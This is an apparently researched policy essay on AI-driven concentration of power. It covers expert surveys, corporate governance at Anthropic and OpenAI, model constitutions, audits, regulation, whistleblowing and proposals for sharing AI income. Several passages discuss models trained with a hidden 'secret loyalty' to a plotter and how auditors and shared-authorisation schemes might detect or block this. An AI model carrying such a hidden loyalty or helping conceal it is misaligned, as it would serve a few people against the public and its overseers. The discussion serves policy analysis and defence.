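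Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, and just 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralization. People who specialise in a danger tend to be the ones who worry about it, and Saeri and colleagues warn that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey asked all the experts about their top concerns, so those answers are better evidence that the worry extends beyond specialists. Power centralization was one of only five risks for which the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with precautions. One expert called it perhaps the "most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

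A smaller European survey concerns democracy more directly. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked policymakers, academics, campaigners and a few people from industry to choose up to three AI risks they considered most prominent for democratic societies. "Concentration of power to AI companies" came first, chosen by 12 of 22 respondents, ahead of disinformation with 10. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems.

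There were so few respondents that each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The study appeared in December 2025, but respondents answered in April and May 2024, before several of the events that now dominate the debate. In a separate question, they chose the most important gaps in the EU's approach to AI regulation. The most common choice, again with 12 votes, combined the power of the largest American AI companies with the threat that industry would capture its regulators. The list of risks to democracy included privacy and surveillance, but not AI that concentrates power in a government.

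## Rules that bind the people who control AI

A rule can stop someone who controls AI from misusing it only if another person can enforce the rule. The enforcer must have the authority to intervene, have enough information to know when to do so, and be hard for the person in control to dismiss. Most checks on AI companies in December 2026 fall short on at least one of these requirements. Their designers also focused mainly on accidents and criminals, and much less on a chief executive or president who might want to seize power.

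### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors, gained its majority gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that special shares let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board.

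If Dario Amodei wanted a model without safeguards for his private use, the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could outvote the other three and dismiss him as chief executive. If they did nothing, the trustees could replace them, because according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees can remove directors as well as select them.

But somebody would have to tell them what he was doing. The trustees also advise the board and leadership but do not manage staff. They and the outside directors depend largely on management for information, and two of the managers, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board.

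The founders may also be able to get around the trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust protects better against one reckless founder than against a united company, because the founders could still overrule it with the employees' support. No public dispute has tested the trust yet.

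### OpenAI's foundation and the dismissal of Altman

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, which runs the business. A safety committee of the foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' interests.

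These powers are strong, but the people who hold them mostly supervise themselves. When the structure took effect in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had similar authority in November 2023, when four of its six members voted to dismiss Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors gave staff almost no explanation. Altman returned within five days because staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

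The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. One could see the staff as a check that worked, since they reversed a decision by four people that nearly everyone at the company opposed. Either way, the outcome depended on hundreds of employees whom OpenAI could not replace. If AI did most of the research, a chief executive would need the support of fewer employees, but so would a board that wanted to dismiss him.

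State officials later had more success than the board. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. They let the reorganisation go ahead that October on conditions that preserved the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. Altman could not dismiss the attorneys general, and they could have taken OpenAI to court.

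Elon Musk also sued OpenAI to try to hold it to its original purpose. On 18 May 2026, after only two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

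The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline, not whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and that Musk promised to appeal what he called a "calendar technicality". Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis, says he had not filed the appeal by mid-August because the judge had not entered the final judgment he needed. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still going ahead, alongside mediation. The judge had also doubted those claims, because she saw "fierce competition" in AI.

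### Rules inside the model

A developer can also train its models to refuse to help with a power grab, much as soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model never to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, it asks Claude to consider whether the person gaining power is using a fair process, is acting openly, and remains accountable to courts, elections or the press. Claude is to refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab even if Anthropic asks.

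OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of AI and to preventing the use of its models for mass surveillance or undermining people's participation in civic life. The Spec also forbids the models to pursue OpenAI's revenue as a goal of their own. It is less explicit than Anthropic's document about what a model should do if the company itself attempts a power grab.

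Each company wrote its own text and can change it. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining through the company's official processes, with good reason, since a model with bad values that resisted correction would be dangerous. As a result, Claude can refuse to help Anthropic's leaders but can't stop them from training a version that will. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

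These rules are therefore most useful against people who can use a model but can't retrain it, such as customers, officials and most employees. Forethought wants to extend them to AI that does AI research. Such a system would refuse to help anyone bypass security or build a secret loyalty into its successor, so a plotter would need human experts or a different model. Publishing the rules also helps, because outsiders can see when a company weakens them. But publishing them doesn't prove that the company trains its models to follow them, and researchers have found that some models' attitude to authoritarian leaders changes with the language of the prompt.

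### Audits and shared authorisation

Auditors looking for a secret loyalty can question an AI system in many situations. With more access, they can also examine its training data, the code that trained it and its internal workings. Forethought recommends examining the training data and code, but does not specifically mention the internal workings. It also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow their published rules.

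Several auditors are better than one if they work in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 40% chance of finding a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one of three independent auditors finds it would then be 78% (1 − 0.6³), which might be enough to deter an executive who would go to prison if caught.

False alarms make audits harder to act on. Suppose that one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and that an auditor detects 40% of these but also flags 5% of the models without one. Among 10,000 models, the auditor would raise 40 justified alarms and 495 false ones. An executive could then plausibly dismiss any single alarm, so auditors need the right to investigate further even if the company objects.

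A company can also require several people to approve its most consequential actions, such as changing a model's rules or using a version without safeguards. Banks do this for large payments, and the American military does it for nuclear weapons. If each of three people has a 10% chance of going along with a plot, and they decide independently, all three will agree one time in a thousand. But if the chief executive has picked three loyalists who would each agree 80% of the time, all three will agree about half the time. So at least one approver should be someone the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss.

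Forethought similarly argues that security around models without safeguards should hold even against senior executives. That is much harder than keeping out strangers, because executives hire the security staff and set their budget.

### Laws on frontier AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public safety or society. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order it off the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, while New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

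Developers can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's rules. The code requires them to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions concentration of power as another systemic risk but does not require them to assess it in every case. The AI Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which is where a coup would be most dangerous.

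The American state laws deal even less directly with the people in charge. The RAISE Act defines serious harm mainly as deaths and damage, so an executive who took over a government without bloodshed might cause none of the harms it covers. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) presents as the feature that sets the state apart.

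California's SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI developers as safe. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. State approval could keep out auditors who are incompetent or too close to a developer. But if developers still choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to mortgage bonds whose issuers were paying them.

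A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, could do more about concentrated control. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is revising it to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would let outsiders see whether one developer was starting to gain a lead over the others. Trahan has not yet released the full text, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

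### Promises and investigations

In the one-page voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee both. None of these commitments concerns who may give the models orders.

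At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and external auditor in place by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it agreed to do, but a company that misses them still faces no penalty.

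A board committee is also a weak check on someone who chooses the board. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and Musk most of SpaceX's. Either founder could decline to re-elect an independent director who objected to how he was using AI.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators, who could learn more than an auditor who visits once a year. Working inside the company, they might notice a few executives secretly using an unreleased model. They would need access to records of internal use and permission to tell someone outside. The promises are voluntary, so unless a contract or a law protects the evaluators, a company could send them away, though doing so would probably hurt its reputation.

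Competition law may make such arrangements harder. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow down AI, and warns that the accord's regular meetings to set standards could raise similar concerns. The worry is legitimate because rivals who meet to discuss safety could also agree to keep out newcomers. A government body could run the meetings, or the law could permit joint work on safety but not on prices or release dates.

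The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal power to obtain information from companies. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also asked for some of their marketing materials and, according to an unnamed source, plans to seek testimony from top executives.

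The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible harm to consumers. Keith (2026) points out in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency's 2024 inquiry was closer to the issue of concentrated power, because it examined how Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's partnerships with AI developers could affect competition. When the FTC confirmed the new investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violations.

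| Check | Is it binding? | What can it do? | Does it address concentrated power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission can test a model, fine its developer or order it off the market | In part, through an example in the code of practice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The state receives incident reports and can fine developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Auditors examine a developer's safety work | No |
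| California SB 813 | As proposed, developers would choose to seek certification | Approved private bodies certify developers | No |
| White House accord | No | Auditors and board committees can warn the company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Outsiders inside the company can notice misuse and warn about it | Not mainly, though they could detect a plot |
| FTC inquiry | Yes, for its document demands | The agency can obtain records and take companies to court | No |

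Measures against accidents still give some protection against plots. If a developer keeps good records for investigating accidents, those records could also reveal a plot. But an auditor hired to look for biological risks may never check whose orders a model puts first.

### When the regulator is the danger

The strongest objection to binding rules is that oversight can move power from founders to a head of state who already commands an army. An official who can delay a model's release can also demand favours in return for approving it, and an official who understands the model better could demand more useful ones.

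A president can pressure an AI company without any new law, as happened in 2026. In February the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked these measures.

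In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him within days, after Trump, who had no vote at Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so. Three years earlier, employees and an investor had forced OpenAI's board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman.

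The officials who oversee AI may also depend on the president. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI while helping to lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. The force's other leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and a senior defence official. There is no evidence that Ferguson has used the investigation to help the president, but a company he can investigate would have good reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

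A president who wanted loyal AI could also put pressure on an unregulated company, and could do so in private, so the objection does not show that leaving founders alone would be safer. It does show that it matters which powers officials receive. A corrupt inspector who can examine a model and block its release, but cannot use it or change its instructions, can do harm but can't command the model. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would make it harder for officials to use the power to block a release to extract concessions.

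### Dividing authority over AI

Forethought mainly recommends against giving any one person or institution enough authority to stage a coup. It says both the legislature and the executive should have staff who understand AI well enough to oversee developers. It also says that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to seize power, and that government AI should not serve a party's interests.

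US states can act as a further check because the president does not appoint their governors or attorneys general. Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged violations of consumer protection law. But in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on such laws.

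The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new audit, incident reporting and risk disclosure duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If he is right, rules meant to restrain big developers could protect them from newcomers. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by covering only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, an amount of computing few companies can afford.

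Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. With 56 senators and about 259 representatives, the Democrats would need around 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 31 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

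### Whistleblowers

An engineer who discovers that colleagues are giving a model a secret loyalty needs to be able to report it without losing their job, because authorities can't stop a plot they don't know about. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks mainly by deaths and damage. The law may therefore not protect this engineer.

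A Utah bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, and let whistleblowers sue. The White House told the state's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, so its opposition is not evidence that it wanted to silence whistleblowers. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it.

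This protection becomes less useful as AI replaces the people who might speak out. Models could in principle report wrongdoing themselves, but Anthropic's constitution tells Claude, for now, not to report it to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic doubts that Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and a false accusation could do serious harm. A developer could instead give its models an approved channel to an outside body, which would check a report before acting on it. The developer would have to keep that channel open even when a report concerned its own leaders.

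### Several suppliers

Forethought also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI can't spread through an entire army. This works less well with few suppliers. Davidson thought 10% of the systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, and five equal suppliers would each have 20%. A government would need more than ten equal suppliers to keep each below 10%, or it would need systems that actively resisted an illegal takeover by the others.

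More suppliers also give a head of state more choice. Within hours of the break with Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. If each supplier sets its own limits, a government can award the largest contracts to whichever company refuses the least. A law that imposed the same limits on all suppliers would prevent this, as long as the courts could enforce it and the president could not waive it.

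Forethought concedes that a powerful leader seizing power could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. But it expects some, such as terms of service that the developer enforces by technical means, to be hard for any one person to remove. It also points out that leaders may consider seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity, so even an imperfect safeguard could prevent an attempt. Leaders have most reason to agree to such safeguards now, while none of them can rule out a rival getting the opportunity.

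## Sharing the income from AI

Even if rules stop founders and presidents from misusing AI, unemployed people will still need something to live on. If wages lose their importance, people will need some other claim on what AI produces. AI companies, economists and politicians have proposed several, from company charities to a 50% tax paid in shares. The proposals differ in who pays, who decides how much, and what happens if the payer refuses. Refusal is the hardest problem, because people whose income depends on a controller's goodwill risk losing that income if they oppose the controller.

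### A promise made before the profits

A windfall clause is a firm's advance commitment to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that the share rise with profit, in brackets like those of an income tax. The brackets depend on the firm's profit as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

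| Part of the firm's profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm's profit is 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the remaining 1%:

0.01 × 0.9% + 0.20 × 1% = 0.209% of gross world product

If the world produces $120 trillion a year, the firm makes a profit of $2.4 trillion and gives away about a tenth of it. That is about $251 billion, or $31 for each person on Earth.

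The promise has a low expected cost for a firm that probably won't have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would have to give away $488 billion a year. They estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, some 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. A firm that made the promise only after it had the profits would be certain to owe $488 billion a year.

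Sharing the income from AI also narrows the gap between winning and losing, which should make a race to build it less reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) uses a game-theory model and finds that firms would gain from joining such a clause in a wide range of situations.

No major AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and promised anything beyond that to its nonprofit. Its reorganisation in October 2025 removed the caps and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. Those shares may well prove worth more than the old promise, but OpenAI was able to rewrite the promise before paying anything under it.

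A signed clause might also be hard to enforce. Courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and a donation is one-sided. *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies several differences between English law and the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, that could make enforcement difficult in the United Kingdom. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry about loopholes and creative accounting. Even without cheating, a firm of any size could owe nothing if it spent all its revenue on chips and factories and so made no profit.

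### What the companies have offered since

In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, 5% is worth $100 billion.

The announcement doesn't make clear how fast the fund would grow. If each step is a rise of half the baseline value, a tenfold rise in value contains 18 steps and could bring the fund to 41% of the shares. If each step is 50% above the one before, a tenfold rise contains only five, and the fund could reach 15%. Either way, the board could leave it at 5%. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah) reported that the company had not yet disclosed the baseline or how it would govern the fund.

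The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares have not gone to anyone outside. Such a company doesn't have to spend a minimum amount each year and can disclose less than a charity, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted there, sees the announcement as a statement of intent to act later. Anthropic also says roughly 20% of its shares will serve the public good. That figure includes pledges by founders and staff, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

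OpenAI's nonprofit already held about $167 billion in OpenAI stock and rights to stock at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $1 for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation received its stake only in October and can't easily sell shares in a private company. It has since committed $1 billion. But American private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, which for holdings of this size would be over $8 billion.

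Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that the company give shares directly to the public, then promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) valued the pledge at about $10.7 billion, or $146 for each of 73 million children. Until Musk transfers the shares, his pledge is as discretionary as Anthropic's fund. After that, each child would own a share he couldn't simply take back, but it would be worth too little to live on and would give them no real say in SpaceX.

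### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of a whole population. Alaska set one up with oil money in 1976. It held a little over $80 billion in 2025 and paid each eligible resident $1,000 that year. Norway's oil fund, worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, doesn't pay residents directly. The government may spend about 3% of it a year through the ordinary budget, which comes to nearly $11,000 per resident.

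OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes an American fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Its other ideas include taxes on robots, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman had also been privately suggesting a government stake in AI companies to Trump administration officials.

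Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with a bill that would make large AI companies hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. It would apply to any company whose yearly AI sales exceed $200 million, now or later (DLN News, 2026). His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and proposes paying out 5% of it each year. Congress has not passed the bill.

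The payment per person is the size of the fund, F, times the fraction it pays out, r, divided by the number of people, N:

payment = rF/N

For Sanders's fund, this is 0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 343 million, or about $1,020 a year for each American. The table applies the same formula to other stakes.

| Fund | Size | Yearly payout | Shared among | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | $2 trillion | 3% | 5.6 million Norwegians | $10,700, through the budget |
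| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | 5% | 343 million Americans | $1,020 |
| The same | $7 trillion | 5% | 8.2 billion people | $43 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $2 trillion | $100 billion | 5% | 343 million Americans | $15 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | 5% | 343 million Americans | $10 |

At today's share prices, none of these AI stakes could replace a wage. If AI companies became 20 times as valuable, Sanders's fund could pay every American about $20,000 a year, while a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay about $200. The payments could also shrink. If the shares earned only 3% a year after inflation, paying out 5% of the fund each year would halve its real value in a little over 30 years.

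A start-up close to $200 million in sales would also have a strong reason to stop growing or move abroad, since its owners could lose half the company by gaining one more customer. A tax that took a small percentage of the stock each year would avoid that sudden loss.

Sanders also wants the fund to vote its shares. The founder in the earlier example owns 13 of 100 shares but has 60% of the votes, because each of those 13 shares carries ten votes. If the company issued 100 new one-vote shares to the fund, the founder would lose the majority but remain the largest voter, with 41% of the votes to the fund's 32% and everyone else's 27%.

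A seven-member commission would control the fund's votes. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. A president who could pack the commission would gain influence over every large AI developer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

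Trump has shown interest in a smaller stake. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for one in June 2026. TIME later asked Trump whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%.

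A 5% government stake in an AI company would add little to the 21% of American corporate profits that the federal government already takes in tax. Out of $100 of profit, the government collects $21, and a 5% stake in the remaining $79 adds about $4 if the company eventually pays everything out. Raising the tax rate to 25% would bring in about the same amount. The company might still prefer to give up the stake, because a government that profits from a company has a reason to protect it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI firms may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

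### Taxing capital or computing power

A state can tax a company without its consent, and already has courts and inspectors to collect the money. Trammell and Patel expect robots to replace labour completely, and conclude that a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital would then be almost the only way to stop extreme inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners could otherwise move their capital to whichever country taxed it least.

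Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), would begin with taxes on consumption, which don't discourage investment. But if AI systems came to use most economic output to build more AI, people's consumption would be too small a part of the economy to tax. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where taking too much early leaves less to harvest later.

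Compute is an obvious thing to tax because data centres are large and hard to hide, but the amount of compute used is a poor measure of what AI earns. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a fixed tax per hour of chip time would raise only about a third as much from the same work a year later. It would also charge a hospital reading scans as much as an advertiser using the same amount of chip time. A tax on profits avoids both problems but misses a company that reinvests everything it earns.

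The state can punish a company that refuses to pay a tax, but companies can persuade legislators to cut it. Congress cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. Voters who no longer work could still reverse such a cut if their votes counted.

### Cash or a share of compute

Basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The money for it would have to come from one of the other proposals. The usual objection is that people will work less. In an American trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Such a reduction would hardly matter in an economy where machines did most jobs.

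In a Kenyan trial, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compared villages where adults had been promised about $22.50 a month for 12 years with villages where they had been promised the same payments for only two. After roughly two years, both groups had received similar amounts, but the people with the longer promise had started more businesses. This suggests that a dependable income is worth more than the same income from a payer who may soon stop. However, the payer was a charity and the villagers were very poor, and no trial can show how a government or company would treat recipients it no longer needed.

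In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a share of compute, which they could use, sell or donate. If each person received a fixed amount and the world total kept growing at its current rate of about 3.3-fold a year, their share of that total would fall to about one four-hundredth of its original size in five years, whereas a fixed percentage would keep pace. But a person with a right to run a developer's model would still depend on that developer to maintain the model and decide what it will do.

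### Bargaining over training data

People who can't strike might still be able to withhold information. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) want writers, researchers and other producers of information to negotiate with AI companies as groups. They argue that competition pushes the price of information towards the cost of making one more copy, which is almost nothing. Producers have survived because of copyright and secrecy, and because it used to take effort to extract what is useful from a large body of work. AI removes much of that effort, so the gains go to whoever has enough capital to act on the information. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", wealth and power end up with very few actors or even one.

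Producers would need to act together, as a simple example shows. Suppose the archives of ten newspapers are worth $100 million to a developer, and any nine of them are worth $99 million because they cover the same events. A paper bargaining alone can ask for at most $1 million, since the developer can do without it, while all ten bargaining together can ask for up to $100 million.

An agreement could also limit how a developer uses the data or require it to report on that use. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law, under which the ten papers might count as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare such groups legal. They also want producers to block AI companies from taking the data without negotiating, and researchers to develop better ways to measure what a given dataset contributes to a model.

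Authors have already won money as a group. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated copies. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic was not paying authors for a general right to refuse to let AI companies train on their books.

This kind of leverage lasts only while developers need new human data, and what existing models have already learned is hard to remove. AI that learns from automated tasks or from other AI systems needs less human data. Bargaining over data therefore looks like a good way to pay journalists and researchers during the next few years, but a poor substitute for wages in general, because a farm worker whose data nobody wants would get nothing.

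### People in other countries

About 96% of people live outside the United States, and most live in countries where no frontier developer pays significant tax. Sanders's dividend and Musk's shares would go only to Americans. A poor country could lose jobs or exports to AI but have no AI developer to tax, and its citizens would have no vote in the country where the developers pay tax.

Governments can tax foreign firms on sales to local customers, but the firms' home governments may retaliate. Canada dropped a planned tax of this kind on large digital companies in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Aid is even less secure. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency the same year, and the people who lost their medicine or food had no legal claim to either.

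O'Keefe and colleagues consider the ability to pay people across borders one of the main advantages of a windfall clause over a national tax. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would hold the money for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. Sharing the $251 billion from the earlier example among everyone would give each person $31 a year, while sharing it among the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would give each of them about $314 a year, or 86 cents a day. The trust would still need a firm to sign up and a court willing to make the firm pay.

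### Making a payment hard to stop

The table compares what the proposals would leave people with if the payer wanted to stop.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides the amount | If the payer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A firm that has signed | A schedule in the contract | Someone must sue, if the law allows it |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic | Its board | Outsiders have no known claim |
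| Musk's shares | Musk | Musk | Children keep only what he has already transferred |
| Public wealth fund | Companies, in stock | Legislators or a commission | The fund keeps its stock, but politicians can cut the dividend |
| Capital or compute tax | Owners or users of AI | Legislators | The state can seize assets, but firms can move or lobby |
| Data bargaining | Developers | Both sides negotiate | Contributors withhold new data |

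Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but it doesn't guarantee the yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising full dividends, but legislators refused to pay them. To secure an income, a constitution therefore has to protect the payment itself, perhaps as a fixed percentage of the fund. However, Alaska had a budget shortfall in 2016, and a guaranteed dividend would have forced deeper cuts elsewhere.

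Individual ownership of AI shares makes it harder for a government to stop everyone's payments at once, but people can sell their shares. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave its citizens about 148 million vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Rigged auctions of state companies contributed at least as much to this concentration as the vouchers did. A law could forbid people to sell their AI shares, but then they couldn't use them to raise money in an emergency.

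Ownership also doesn't guarantee income. A founder with a majority of the votes can choose directors who never pay a dividend, or who issue so many new shares that existing shares represent only a tiny part of the company. Citizens' shares would therefore need protection against dilution, and either a required payout or enough votes to force one.

Transferring shares early avoids the problem that the eventual winner will have little reason to give up any of its income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power may be feasible only before an intelligence explosion, partly because nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose five equally matched companies each expect a 20% chance of winning the whole market. If each agreed to exchange a tenth of its shares with the others and give another tenth to the public, it would be better protected against losing than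 it is now.

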